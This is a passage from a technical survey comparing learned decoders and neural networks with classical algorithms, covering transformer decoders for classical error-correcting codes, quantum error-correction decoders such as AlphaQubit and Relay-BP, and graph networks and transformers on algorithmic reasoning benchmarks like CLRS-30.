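The other main change is to the attention itself. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a bit has to take information from some check even if none is relevant. Lau and colleagues subtract a second attention pattern, computed without the mask, to cancel this irrelevant information. The second pattern also covers checks that do not include the bit, so the mask no longer strictly limits attention.

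The new decoder was compared with two other transformers, ECCT and CrossMPT, and with 20 rounds of belief propagation. All three transformers had six layers of width 128. At length 128 and a frame error rate of 10⁻², the new decoder was about 0.2 dB better than belief propagation, which corresponds to 4 or 5% less power. It was still competitive at length 204. At lengths 408 and 816 it remained the best of the transformers, but all three were clearly behind belief propagation.

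Lau and colleagues suggest that a width of 128 may be too small for the longer codes, but did not test wider networks. Another possible reason is that belief propagation improves with length, because a long sparse graph can have fewer short cycles. These results show how the gap changes with problem size, not with compute.

On a polar (128,64) code, the new decoder was 0.2 dB better than CrossMPT and 0.3 dB better than ECCT. But belief propagation is a weak baseline for polar codes. The usual decoder for these codes, successive cancellation list decoding, keeps several candidate codewords while it decides one bit after another. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that transformers still perform significantly worse than this decoder.

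### Error floors

Many applications need extremely low error rates, and ECCT has trouble reaching them. Taewoo Park, Seong-Joon Park and colleagues (2025), in *Lowering the Error Floor of Error Correction Code Transformer*, found that ECCT's frame error rate stops falling steeply once the signal is strong, an effect called an error floor. Belief propagation also has an error floor on LDPC codes, but ECCT has one even on BCH codes, where conventional decoders have none.

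ECCT lacks a guarantee that a simple classical decoder provides. A hard-decision decoder rounds every received value to a bit and then corrects any pattern of up to t errors, where t is 3 for the BCH (31,16) and (63,45) codes. ECCT sometimes fails on words with three or fewer errors and can introduce new ones.

Park and colleagues put one hard-decision decoder before ECCT to handle the easy words and another after it to correct the errors ECCT leaves. They then trained ECCT only on words with more than t errors and penalised it only when more than t errors remained. The table gives the number of wrong codewords per 100,000.

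| Decoder | (31,16), 4 dB | (31,16), 6 dB | (63,45), 4 dB | (63,45), 6 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT | 1,520 | 29 | 6,410 | 47 |
| With both hard-decision decoders | 647 | 7.3 | 2,910 | 8.6 |
| With both and the new training | 223 | 0.5 | 2,260 | 4.3 |

At 6 dB, the full combination reduced frame errors by a factor of 53 on the shorter code and 11 on the longer one. It matched maximum-likelihood decoding on the shorter code. Most of the benefit of adding the two classical decoders came from the second, because ECCT often reduces the number of errors without removing them all.

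### Ordered statistics decoding

Belief propagation is the natural opponent for a transformer that passes messages, but it is not the best classical decoder for short dense codes. Yuan and colleagues compared ECCT and CrossMPT with ordered statistics decoding, which works as follows:

1. Sort the received values by magnitude.
2. Find the k most reliable bits that together determine the rest of the codeword, and round them.
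3. Compute the remaining bits from these k bits, which gives a candidate codeword.
4. Flip each of the k bits in turn, compute the remaining bits again, and keep the candidate that best fits the received values.

Stopping after the third step is called order 0, and including the fourth is called order 1. Order 1 can find the right codeword if at most one of the k bits is wrong.

On BCH (31,16) and (63,51), both transformers, ECCT and CrossMPT, beat order 0, but order 1 beat them both and came close to maximum likelihood on the shorter code. On BCH (127,64), order 1 was about 2 dB better than the transformers, so it needed about 37% less power. The transformers did worse than even hard-decision decoding on this code, and increasing the number of layers from 6 to 10 helped only slightly.

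Yuan and colleagues conclude that their results raise serious doubts about neural decoders for short and medium code lengths. But they tested only the original ECCT and CrossMPT, and only on BCH codes. Better masks or added hard-decision decoders would narrow the gap, at least on the shortest code. Ordered statistics decoding also needs much more computation at higher orders. With k = 64, order 2 adds 2,016 candidates and order 3 adds another 41,664.

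This algorithm has no trained parts and uses an exact description of the code. It approximates only by limiting the number of flips it tries, and trying more flips improves the result but takes more computation. In that respect, it resembles the search methods Sutton recommends more than the hand-written knowledge he warns against.

### Operations per decoded word

Choukroun and Wolf describe ECCT as more accurate than earlier neural decoders at a fraction of their time complexity. The comparison with classical decoders looks very different. Yan and colleagues counted the multiply-accumulate operations (a multiplication followed by an addition) for an ECCT with 18.9 million parameters. The other figures below are rough estimates.

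| Decoder | Code | Operations per word |
|---|---|---|
| ECCT, 18.9 million parameters | LDPC (121,60) | 3.5 billion |
| Multi-code decoder, 14.2 million parameters | LDPC (121,60) | 2.7 billion |
| Belief propagation, 50 rounds | LDPC (121,60) | 0.3 million |
| ECCT, 1.2 million parameters | BCH (127,64) | 230 million |
| Ordered statistics decoding, order 1 | BCH (127,64) | 0.5 million, mostly on single bits |

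The estimate for belief propagation assumes about 650 edges and ten operations per edge in each round. Even if belief propagation needed ten times as many operations as estimated, ECCT would still need about 1,000 times as many as belief propagation. *Deep Learning Methods for Improved Decoding of Linear Codes* (2017) reports that neural belief propagation adds only one multiplication per incoming message, so it still takes little computation. Yuan and colleagues leave a precise complexity comparison to future work.

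The mask reduces computation less than its sparsity suggests. The counts by Yan and colleagues equal the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so most of the computation transforms each token separately, which the mask does not affect. Transformers run well in parallel, and on a graphics card ECCT decoded 256 words of the LDPC code in 4.7 milliseconds. But a phone or a base station has limited power, and Yan and colleagues concede that their decoder may use more memory, power and computing resources than decoders without learning.

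### One decoder for many codes

Belief propagation and ordered statistics decoding work with any linear code, given its matrix, but ECCT needs separate training for each code. In *A Foundation Model for Error Correction Codes*, Choukroun and Wolf (2024) trained a single transformer on several codes and applied it to codes it was not trained on. The model scales attention by a learned function of the distance between two nodes in the Tanner graph instead of using a mask, so a new code changes only the distances. With BCH (63,45) at 5 dB, it made 6.6 bit errors per 10,000, compared with 5.6 for an ECCT trained on that code alone. It also took 19 times as long as ECCT to decode the LDPC (121,60) code.

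The decoder by Yan and colleagues also covers polar, LDPC and BCH codes. It pads shorter words with zeros up to a maximum length of 128 bits. Using one decoder for all three families could simplify hardware, because their conventional decoders use different circuits. In the table of bit errors, the shared network beats the separately trained ECCT on all four dense codes but on only one of the four sparse ones.

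The transformer decoder is less flexible than a classical algorithm. A code longer than 128 bits would need a larger network and new training. Yan and colleagues also had to fine-tune the decoder for the MacKay and CCSDS codes, which were not in the original training mix, whereas belief propagation needed only each code's parity-check matrix. After fine-tuning, the decoder made 16% fewer bit errors than belief propagation at 5 dB on the MacKay code and 36% fewer on the CCSDS code.

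## Quantum error correction: algorithmic decoders against learned ones

In the tests of classical codes, researchers simulated the noise, so the decoders could use an exact model of it. Quantum computing engineers know the code exactly but the noise of a real chip only roughly, so a decoder can gain accuracy by learning from the chip's data. On real chips, Google's transformer AlphaQubit made up to 16% fewer errors than the best algorithmic decoder tested against it. When both relied on the same noise model, they were about equally accurate.

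### The surface code and its syndrome

A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can suffer a bit flip, a phase flip or both. Bausch, Senior and colleagues (2024), in *Learning high-accuracy error decoding for quantum processors*, put the error rate of today's physical qubits at 0.1% to 1% per operation. Factoring a 2,000-bit number would need a rate of about 10⁻¹². Quantum error-correcting codes are meant to close this gap by encoding one logical qubit in many physical ones.

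The surface code stores a logical qubit in a grid of d × d data qubits, with d² − 1 measure qubits between them. Each measure qubit checks the parity of the two to four data qubits around it. Reading the data qubits would destroy the stored state, so the chip reads them only at the end. The distance d is the smallest number of errors that can change the logical qubit without changing the result of any check. A distance-5 code needs 49 physical qubits, and a distance-23 code needs 1,057.

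The checks can themselves give wrong results, so the chip repeats them, about once per microsecond on superconducting hardware. The syndrome is the record of their outcomes over time. A detection event occurs when a check gives a different result from the cycle before. The decoder uses the syndrome to decide whether the errors flipped the logical qubit's value. It doesn't need to identify each error, because many error patterns have the same effect on the logical qubit.

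The usual measure of accuracy is the logical error per cycle, ε. After n cycles, the share of wrong answers is

½ × (1 − (1 − 2ε)ⁿ)

### Matching and tensor networks

In the surface code, a single bit flip usually changes two checks, so detection events tend to come in pairs. Minimum-weight perfect matching uses a graph in which each possible error is an edge between the two detection events it would cause. An error with probability p has weight log((1 − p)/p). The algorithm pairs each detection event with another, or connects it to the boundary of the grid, so that the total weight is as low as possible. This gives the most likely set of errors if errors are independent and each causes at most two detection events.

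The weights depend on the noise model. Suppose two detection events could come from either a single error, which the model gives a probability of 0.1% and so a weight of 6.9, or two errors of 1% each, with a total weight of 9.2. Matching picks the single error because its weight is lower. But if that error's true probability is 0.001%, its weight should be 11.5, and the two errors are the better explanation.

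Matching is fast, but it finds only the single most likely error pattern. Suppose that pattern has a probability of 4% and flips the logical value, while three other patterns that fit the same syndrome have probabilities of 2% each and leave the value unchanged. Matching returns "flip", although "no flip" is more likely by 6% to 4%. A tensor-network decoder avoids this mistake by approximately summing the probabilities of all the patterns that lead to each answer. It still needs a noise model, and Bausch and colleagues call it impractical for larger distances because it requires too much computation.

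Several algorithms lie between these two. Correlated matching adjusts the weights to account for errors that flip both bit and phase. Libra combines the solutions of many matching decoders and comes close to the best possible accuracy, but takes longer.

Real chips violate the assumption of independent errors. Qubits can leak into states other than 0 and 1 and stay there for several cycles, and neighbouring gates can disturb each other (crosstalk). Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, simulated one of their chips with a model that included both effects. The model still overestimated by 20% how strongly increasing the code distance suppresses errors.

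### How AlphaQubit works

AlphaQubit keeps one vector for each check and processes the syndrome cycle by cycle:

1. It adds the new measurement and detection event to each check's vector.
2. Three transformer layers update the vectors. Attention connects all pairs of checks, and convolutions pass information between nearby ones.
3. After the last cycle, a readout network turns the vectors into the probability of a logical error.

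The network uses the same weights for every cycle, so it can decode experiments of any length. Trained on 25 cycles, it stayed accurate for 100,000. It has no graph of possible errors and no matching step. The parts of the problem's structure that it keeps are the repetition over time, the layout of the checks and, in the readout, the position of the logical qubit's rows and columns.

This structure helped AlphaQubit scale to distance 11 with 5.4 million parameters. An LSTM, a recurrent network without the structure, failed to scale that far with 200 million.

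Because real data are scarce, Bausch and colleagues pretrained the network on up to 2 billion simulated experiments. They then fine-tuned it on half of the 650,000 real runs for each code location and measurement basis on Google's Sycamore chip, and tested it on the other half.

### Accuracy on real chips

The table compares AlphaQubit with the most accurate algorithmic decoder in each experiment. The last two chips are more recent than Sycamore.

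| Chip | Distance | Algorithmic decoder | Its errors per 1,000 cycles | AlphaQubit's errors per 1,000 cycles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycamore | 3 | Tensor network | 30.28 | 29.01 | 4% |
| Sycamore | 5 | Tensor network | 29.15 | 27.48 | 6% |
| Willow, 105 qubits | 3 | Libra | 7.12 | 6.50 | 9% |
| Willow, 105 qubits | 5 | Libra | 3.49 | 3.03 | 13% |
| Willow, 105 qubits | 7 | Libra | 1.71 | 1.43 | 16% |
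| 72-qubit chip | 3 | Libra | 6.1 | 5.9 | 3% |
| 72-qubit chip | 5 | Libra | 2.70 | 2.69 | 0% |

AlphaQubit's lead over the tensor network on Sycamore is small. After 25 cycles at distance 5, AlphaQubit gives the wrong answer in 37.8% of runs and the tensor network in 38.9%. About half of this lead comes from averaging the outputs of 20 separately trained networks.

Matching decoders did worse than the tensor network on Sycamore. The trade outlet IoT World Today reports a 30% lead for AlphaQubit over correlated matching, but does not give the code distance. Bausch and colleagues also simulated a future chip with leakage, crosstalk and analogue readouts, which indicate how certain each measurement is. They gave correlated matching the analogue readouts too, and a noise model tuned to the simulation. AlphaQubit made 20% fewer errors than correlated matching at distance 3, 29% fewer at distance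 9 and 20% fewer at distance 11, where training was harder.

With binary readouts at distance 11, plain matching made about 41 errors per million cycles, correlated matching 12 and AlphaQubit 9. Improving the matching algorithm removed about 29 errors per million cycles, while replacing the improved algorithm with a network removed only about 3 more.

### Speed and larger distances

A decoder has to process each cycle in about a microsecond, or it falls behind the chip and a backlog grows. AlphaQubit took 24 microseconds. Its computation also grows steeply with code distance d, roughly as d⁴ according to the survey *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026), because the number of checks grows as d² and attention compares every pair. A distance-5 code has 24 checks and a distance-11 code has 120, so the larger code has 25 times as many pairs. Bausch and colleagues suggest restricting attention to some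 of the pairs, much as UEPS does for MRI.

Google's real-time matching decoder kept up with the 72-qubit chip for a million cycles at distance 5, returning its result an average of 63 microseconds after the last measurement. It made 3.5 errors per 1,000 cycles, compared with AlphaQubit's 2.69, so the real-time requirement raised the error rate by about 30%.

*A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025) introduced AlphaQubit 2, a faster successor. It compresses several cycles into one step, and its transformer layers can process many steps in parallel. It also drops the convolutions, which makes it more generic than the original. The table gives its results on simulated noise, including results for the colour code, an alternative to the surface code that makes some logical operations easier.

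| Version | Code | Distance | Microseconds per cycle | Logical errors per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Surface | 11 | Under 1 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Full | Surface | 11 | About 6 times the real-time version | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Full | Surface | 23 | 30 | 7.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Full | Colour | 27 | Under 100 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The real-time version makes about twice as many errors as the full one at distance 11, but fewer than other decoders that are fast enough. It also decodes the colour code in real time up to distance 9. "Real time" here refers to throughput. The delay between the last measurement and the answer can reach 500 microseconds, and Senior and colleagues have yet to work on reducing it.

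On the surface code at distance 23, the full version of AlphaQubit 2 is about as accurate as Libra and faster. The speed comparison is unfair to Libra, though, because AlphaQubit 2 ran on a specialised AI chip and Libra on an ordinary processor. Senior and colleagues also point out that Libra spends most of its running time on one calculation for which a more efficient method exists.

The colour code is a stronger case for a learned decoder because it has no algorithmic decoder that is both fast and accurate. Chromobius is fast but much less accurate. Tesseract, which searches for the most likely errors, is nearly optimal but was too slow to test beyond distance 7 in this comparison. AlphaQubit 2 stays close to Tesseract's extrapolated accuracy up to distance 23 but falls below it at 27.

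Training becomes harder as codes get better, because logical errors become too rare to learn from. At distance 23, the network trained on about 3.6 × 10¹¹ simulated cycles, which would contain only about 26 logical errors at its final error rate. Senior and colleagues trained partly on noisier examples and started with smaller distances to get around this.

Matching decoders can also gain speed by dividing the syndrome into overlapping windows and decoding them in parallel. AlphaQubit gives only one answer for the whole experiment, so its decoding can't be split this way. *Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) instead trains a network to produce consistent answers for separate windows, so the work can be divided as it already is in algorithmic decoders.

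### Better decoding or a better noise model

AlphaQubit's lead could come from its architecture, which is not tied to a particular decoding algorithm, or from its information about the chip's noise. These comparisons help distinguish between the two explanations.

| Test | Algorithmic decoder | Noise model of the algorithm | Training data of the network | Network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycamore, before fine-tuning | Tensor network | Fitted to the chip | Samples from the same model | None |
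| Sycamore, distance 5, after fine-tuning | Tensor network | Fitted to the chip | Simulations and real runs | 6% |
| Willow, distance 7 | Libra | Weights optimised on chip data | Simulations and real runs | 16% |
| Simulated surface code, distance 23 | Libra | Matches the simulation | Simulations of the same type of noise | None |

The two ties suggest that the unconstrained architecture is not inherently better at decoding. The tensor network and Libra already come close to the best accuracy possible under their noise model, so a learned decoder has little room to improve on them. On Sycamore, AlphaQubit overtook the tensor network only after it was trained on data from real runs.

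Fitting an algorithm's noise model to the chip narrows the learned decoder's lead but does not eliminate it. For Willow, Google Quantum AI tuned the matching weights on chip data to reduce logical errors. In a test with repetition codes, a simpler type of code, such tuning reduced errors by about 10% relative to a generic noise model. AlphaQubit still made 16% fewer errors than the tuned Libra at distance 7, probably because tuning can correct the probabilities in the graph but cannot add leakage or other effects that the graph cannot represent and the network can learn.

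The amount of data may also matter. The network had 19,880 real training runs per experiment length for Willow but only 1,700 for the 72-qubit chip, where its lead nearly disappeared. The chips also differ, so this is suggestive at best. A better test would give an algorithmic decoder a model of leakage and crosstalk, fit it to the same runs as the network, and compare the two. Bausch and colleagues leave a comparison with a leakage-aware matching decoder to future work.

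This result fits Sutton's argument better than the results for classical codes, since the built-in model is incomplete and the network can learn what the model leaves out. But the network still needs the algorithm designers' knowledge, which it gets through billions of simulated examples, and it needs new training data for each chip. The review *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) warns that learned decoders generalise poorly between noise models and need more training as code size grows. AlphaQubit 2 did handle a sixteenfold range of noise strengths without retraining, but the type of noise stayed the same.

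### Relay-BP

Quantum low-density parity-check codes can protect a logical qubit with fewer physical qubits than the surface code. Belief propagation is a natural decoder for them, but it often fails to converge, partly because several equally likely errors can produce the same syndrome.

Suppose a failed check covers two qubits, each with an error probability of 1% and therefore a log-likelihood ratio of 4.6. An error on either one would explain the failure. In min-sum, a simplified form of belief propagation, the check sends each qubit a message of −4.6, which adds to the qubit's initial 4.6 to give 0. The algorithm treats the two qubits identically, so it flips both or neither, and the check still fails in either case.

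Researchers at IBM proposed a remedy, Relay-BP, in *Improved belief propagation is sufficient for real-time decoding of quantum memory* (2025). It gives each qubit a memory of its previous total:

ratio in this round = (1 − γ) × original ratio + γ × total after the previous round

The memory strength γ differs between qubits and can be negative. With γ = 0.5 for the first qubit and −0.2 for the second, their log-likelihood ratios in the next round are 2.3 and 5.5. Adding the message of −4.6 to each gives −2.3 and 0.9, so the decoder flips only the first qubit and the check holds.

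If a run gets stuck, or if the decoder is set to collect several solutions, Relay-BP starts another run from the last run's totals, using new memory strengths. It then returns the most likely solution it has found. It has no trained network, and each step remains readable, although the memory term does not follow from probability theory. As in neural belief propagation, departing from the exact formula improves the result on graphs with loops.

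The previous standard method, BP+OSD, runs ordered statistics decoding whenever belief propagation fails. Relay-BP does substantially better than BP+OSD on bivariate bicycle codes, a leading family of quantum LDPC codes, according to *Dithered Belief Propagation for Real-Time Quantum Memory Decoding* (2026). On surface codes, *First fault-tolerant quantum memory demonstration for a generalized superfast encoding* (2026) describes Relay-BP as comparable to or better than matching in accuracy. Relay-BP's simple messages also suit FPGAs, chips that engineers can configure for one task.

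Belief propagation decoders are still improving. The dithered belief propagation paper reports that its qDither variant is more accurate than Relay-BP at higher noise levels and uses 98% fewer multiplications, but somewhat more additions.

There still seems to be no direct comparison of Relay-BP and a neural decoder. Relay-BP is comparable to matching on the surface code, and AlphaQubit beats matching there, but these separate results don't settle which decoder is better. Relay-BP also takes the probability of each error as an input, so it would have the same difficulty as matching when a chip's noise differs from the model. A fair test would use data from a real chip, fit Relay-BP's probabilities to it, and give both decoders the same time per cycle.

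## Textbook algorithms: graph networks against transformers

Textbook algorithms for sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a road network give the right answer for inputs of any size, whereas belief propagation only approximates the best decoder and the noise model of a quantum chip is never complete. Researchers train networks to imitate these textbook algorithms because testing a network on large inputs quickly shows whether it has learned a general procedure or only patterns in its training examples. Graph networks handled larger inputs much better than the small language models that researchers tested in 2024. But perfect accuracy on inputs 100 times larger required a network that had parts of the algorithm written into it and was trained on the algorithm's individual steps.

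### Learning one step or the whole loop

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source to every other node of a graph. It starts with 0 at the source and infinity everywhere else, then repeats one update:

distance of u = minimum over all v of ( distance of v + cost of the edge from v to u )

Here v can also be u itself, with an edge length of 0. Suppose a graph has four nodes and five one-way edges with these lengths: A to B is 4, A to C is 1, C to B is 2, B to D is 1 and C to D is 5. With A as the source, the distances change as follows.

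| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In round 2, B's distance falls to 3 because the route through C has length 1 + 2. D's distance is still based on B's old value of 4, so it doesn't reach 4 until round 3.

A graph network has the same layout. If its nodes combine messages by taking the minimum, the small trained module that computes each message only has to learn to add two numbers. Every round uses the same module, so this graph gives it 15 additions to train on, one for each of the five edges in each of the three rounds.

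A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network without this structure, would receive the edge costs as a list. The distance to D is then the minimum over every possible route:

min( AD, AB + BD, AC + CD, AB + BC + CD, AC + CB + BD )

The MLP's structure doesn't carry what it learns about the edge AB over to the edge CB, so it has to learn each part of this expression separately. A graph with 16 nodes has about 240 billion routes between two nodes. The MLP could avoid listing them by carrying out the rounds in its layers, but then it would have to learn the loop as well as the addition. An MLP trained on four nodes also can't accept a fifth.

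Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, called this match between a network and an algorithm algorithmic alignment. A network aligns with an algorithm if it would run the algorithm once each of its modules computed the right function. The measure of alignment is

M = number of modules × number of examples needed to learn the hardest module's function

and a lower M means better alignment. If a graph network has four modules and the hardest function takes 1,000 examples to learn, M is 4,000. An MLP has only one module, but its function is the entire loop.

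Xu and colleagues proved that about M examples are enough to learn the whole algorithm. Their proof assumes that the modules train one after another, each with the correct intermediate results as labels, and that small errors don't grow as they pass through the network. *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022) adds that the result holds in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealised description of very wide networks. For a simple function, the sum of squared differences between all pairs of objects, the ratio of the MLP's bound on the number of examples to the graph network's grows with the square of the number of objects, so it is on the order of 100 for ten objects.

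The main experiment used a game that amounts to a shortest-path problem with unknown edge costs, which the network also has to learn. Bellman-Ford would need seven rounds, but a graph network with four rounds scored 94% and one with seven scored 95%. Doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised accuracy by 23% for the four-round network but by only 0.2% for Deep Sets, which processes each object separately and adds up the results. All the networks fitted their training data perfectly, so they differed only in how well they generalised.

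A simpler task shows how much the form of the input matters. The networks had to find the difference between the highest and lowest value in a set of objects. An MLP scored 9% and Deep Sets scored 96%. When Xu and colleagues sorted the objects by value first, the MLP scored 100%, because it only had to subtract the first entry from the last.

None of these baselines is a transformer. Like a graph network, a transformer layer applies one shared function to every pair of nodes, so it has much of the alignment that an MLP lacks. It differs from Bellman-Ford mainly in averaging messages instead of taking the minimum, and in using separate weights for each layer. Alignment therefore predicts a much smaller gap between graph networks and transformers than between graph networks and MLPs.

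### The CLRS-30 benchmark

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) collects thirty algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, including methods for sorting, searching, matching strings, finding paths and solving geometric problems. The benchmark leaves out problems with numerical answers, so in a shortest-path task the network has to predict the route, not its length.

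The training data also contain "hints", which record the algorithm's state after each step. When insertion sort receives the list 4, 3, 1, 2, it produces

- 3, 4, 1, 2
- 1, 3, 4, 2
- 1, 2, 3, 4

Each number is a node, and the state consists of pointers from each node to the one before it in the list. The network learns to predict the next state from the current one, using the same weights at every step. In tests, it continues from its own predictions, but the benchmark supplies the number of steps, so it does not have to determine when to stop. Hints provide the intermediate labels that the theorem by Xu and colleagues assumes.

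Veličković and colleagues trained each network on 1,000 examples with 16 nodes and tested it on inputs with 64. They measured performance with micro-F1, which is roughly the share of correct answers across all nodes. On new inputs with 16 nodes, a general message-passing network (MPNN), in which all nodes exchange messages, did best on most algorithms and scored over 90% on nearly all of them, but it lost this lead on inputs with 64 nodes.

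| Network | Exchange of messages | Average score with 64 nodes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | None | 42.72 |
| Graph attention network | All pairs, averaged with attention weights | 43.17 |
| MPNN | All pairs, keeping the largest values | 44.99 |
| Pointer graph network | Only pairs linked by the input or the hints | 50.84 |

The pointer graph network is also a message-passing network, but its connections are more tightly constrained. Veličković and colleagues suggest that the MPNN's extra freedom makes it more likely to overfit to details such as the size of the training graphs. The MPNN still did slightly better on graph algorithms, scoring 62.79% against the pointer graph network's 60.25%.

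The graph attention network, the closest of these to a transformer, scored only 1.8 points lower than the MPNN. Deep Sets, which passes no messages between nodes, did nearly as well as both, so the small gap doesn't show that attention works well here. On the larger inputs, the learned messages contributed little to the average score.

### Better training and messages between edges

Later the same year, Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, raised the average to 74.14%. Many of their changes concerned training:

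- They generated new examples throughout training, with up to 16 nodes instead of exactly 16.
- They replaced the evenly spaced numbers that mark each node's position with random ones in the same order, so that the network couldn't rely on a fixed spacing.
- They stopped replacing the network's predictions with correct hints during training, since correct hints aren't available in tests.

Other changes built more knowledge of the algorithms into the network. A gate leaves each node's state unchanged by default, because a typical step of an algorithm alters only a few nodes. For sorting, the output stage pushes the answer towards a valid reordering of the list.

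The network, Triplet-GMPNN, also sends messages between edges. The reason is easiest to see in the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest distance between every pair of nodes by repeating

distance(i, j) = minimum over k of ( distance(i, k) + distance(k, j) )

This update combines two edges to change a third, but an ordinary graph network updates only nodes. Triplet-GMPNN computes a short message for every three nodes i, j and k, keeps the largest values over k, and uses them to update the edge from i to j.

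The same improvements raised the pointer graph network's average from 50.84% to 69.31%, which left it below the fully connected Triplet-GMPNN. The restricted network's original advantage probably came partly from a training set-up that encouraged overfitting, because letting all nodes communicate no longer lowered the average once the training examples were more varied.

Ibarz and colleagues also trained one network on all thirty algorithms at once, with a shared message-passing module and separate input and output layers for each algorithm. On average it matched the networks trained on one algorithm each, and it did better on several tasks. A network built around the structure of graph algorithms could therefore also learn sorting and geometry algorithms.

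Some of the built-in structure may be wrong for particular tasks. For example, taking the maximum of the messages ignores their order, but many algorithms process items in sequence. *Recurrent Aggregators in Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) replaces the maximum with a recurrent network that reads messages one after another, and reports encouraging results on sequential algorithms. The recurrent network also needs more memory, and the version with triplets did not fit on the graphics card for four of the thirty algorithms.

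### The Edge Transformer

Müller, Kusuma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Graph Transformers*, tested a transformer on CLRS-30 whose attention also works on groups of three nodes. The Edge Transformer, which other researchers had introduced in 2021, keeps a vector for every pair of nodes. To update the pair (i, j), it looks at each possible intermediate node l:

update of (i, j) = sum over l of weight(i, l, j) × value(i, l, j)

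The attention weight depends on how well a query from the pair (i, l) matches a key from the pair (l, j), and the value combines the vectors of the same two pairs. Müller and colleagues call this triangular attention, and it suits chains of relations. If Ann's mother is Beth and Beth's mother is Carol, the update for Ann and Carol can combine these facts into "grandmother". A standard transformer has no vector for a pair of people, so it has to store their relation indirectly in the vectors for the individual people.

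The Edge Transformer's attention has the same form as the Floyd-Warshall update, so the model is not a generic transformer, even though its layers do not come from any particular algorithm.

The highest averages that Müller and colleagues list over the thirty algorithms are 85.02% for the Edge Transformer and 82.89% for Triplet-GMPNN, but these come from different training set-ups. For the Edge Transformer, the team used inputs with 32 nodes to choose which version of the network to keep, which favours versions that work on larger inputs. Triplet-GMPNN instead had a modification meant to reduce its reliance on memory of earlier steps, since the next step of a classical algorithm depends only on the current state. This table lists the set-ups in separate rows, starting with the standard one, which the paper uses for its main comparison.

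| Set-up | Triplet-GMPNN (%) | Edge Transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.98 | 80.13 |
| Selection on inputs with 32 nodes | 78.00 | 85.02 |
| Less reliance on earlier steps | 82.89 | Not reported |

With matching set-ups, the Edge Transformer leads by 4 to 7 points. A relational transformer, which also represents edges but lacks triangular attention, scored 66.18% in the standard set-up, well below both networks that process three nodes at a time. How a network exchanges information between nodes therefore seems to matter more than whether it is a transformer.

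The Edge Transformer's lead over Triplet-GMPNN may partly come from extra computation. Both networks consider every group of three nodes, but the Edge Transformer uses 192 numbers for each group, while Triplet-GMPNN uses only 8. The Edge Transformer also runs three layers per step. With 64 nodes, its triangular attention covers 262,144 combinations, compared with 4,096 pairs in standard attention. A test of a single small layer on a modern graphics card went up to only 700 nodes, and even that required an optimised implementation.

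Alignment with an algorithm does not guarantee a high score. In the standard set-up, the Edge Transformer scored 99.8% on breadth-first search but 61.5% on Floyd-Warshall, its worst result on a graph algorithm, even though its attention has the right form for it. It scored 99.2% on a simple string-matching algorithm and 10.5% on Knuth-Morris-Pratt, a faster one. Both algorithms find the same pattern in the same text, so the difference most likely comes from the steps the network has to imitate. Supervising a network on an algorithm's steps can therefore make a task harder if those steps are difficult to learn.

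### Forcing the network to use discrete states

Networks fail on larger inputs partly because softmax attention becomes less focused. Suppose the correct neighbour's attention score is 5 higher than every other candidate's. It receives 91% of the weight with 16 candidates, 70% with 64, and only 8% with 1,600. At that point the average consists mostly of irrelevant messages, even though the network ranks the candidates correctly. Small numerical errors also accumulate when the network feeds its own output back in for hundreds of steps.

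Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, removed both problems by building in more of what makes classical algorithms exact. They started from a transformer layer that follows the edges of the graph and made three changes:

1. After every step, each node and edge has to be in one of a small number of states, such as "visited" or "not visited".
2. Each node receives exactly one message per attention head, from the neighbour with the highest score.
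3. Quantities such as edge costs and distances stay outside the learned vectors. The network can use them to choose between neighbours, and it can order a few exact operations, such as moving a number along an edge or adding two numbers.

In the four-node example, this network would only have to learn when to add the length of the edge from C to B to C's distance, not that 1 + 2 = 3.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tested the network on SALSA-CLRS, a 2023 benchmark with much larger inputs than CLRS-30. Training graphs have at most 16 nodes. Test graphs have up to 1,600 nodes and relatively few edges. The six tasks are breadth-first search, depth-first search, shortest paths, Prim's algorithm (which finds the tree connecting all nodes with the lowest total edge weight), independent sets (groups of nodes without edges between them) and eccentricity (the greatest distance from a given node). The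 table compares the discrete network with a pointer graph network.

| Task | Pointer network, correct nodes, 16 nodes (%) | Pointer network, correct nodes, 1,600 nodes (%) | Pointer network, fully correct graphs, 1,600 nodes (%) | Discrete network, fully correct graphs, 1,600 nodes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100 | 98.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Depth-first search | 82.0 | 23.1 | 0 | 100 |
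| Shortest paths | 99.3 | 84.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Prim's algorithm | 96.4 | 66.8 | 0 | 100 |
| Independent set | 99.8 | 98.9 | 5.2 | 100 |
| Eccentricity | – | – | 83.0 | 100 |

For breadth-first search, average accuracy over nodes can be misleading. The pointer network gets 98.5% of the nodes right but no complete graph right, since an output with 24 of 1,600 nodes wrong is not the correct search tree. Similarly, a decoder can have a low bit error rate and still have a high frame error rate.

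The discrete network was also perfect when Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained one network on all six tasks. Without the discrete states, it did no better than the baselines.

A finite number of states also means the network can be verified. Each node's next state depends only on its current state and the one message it receives per head, so a person can list every combination and check the result. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova did this for their trained networks and confirmed that each follows its algorithm on graphs of any size. Such a check is much stronger evidence than a test score, and it is rare for a trained network. It covers the individual steps but not the decision to stop, because the number of steps comes from the original algorithm.

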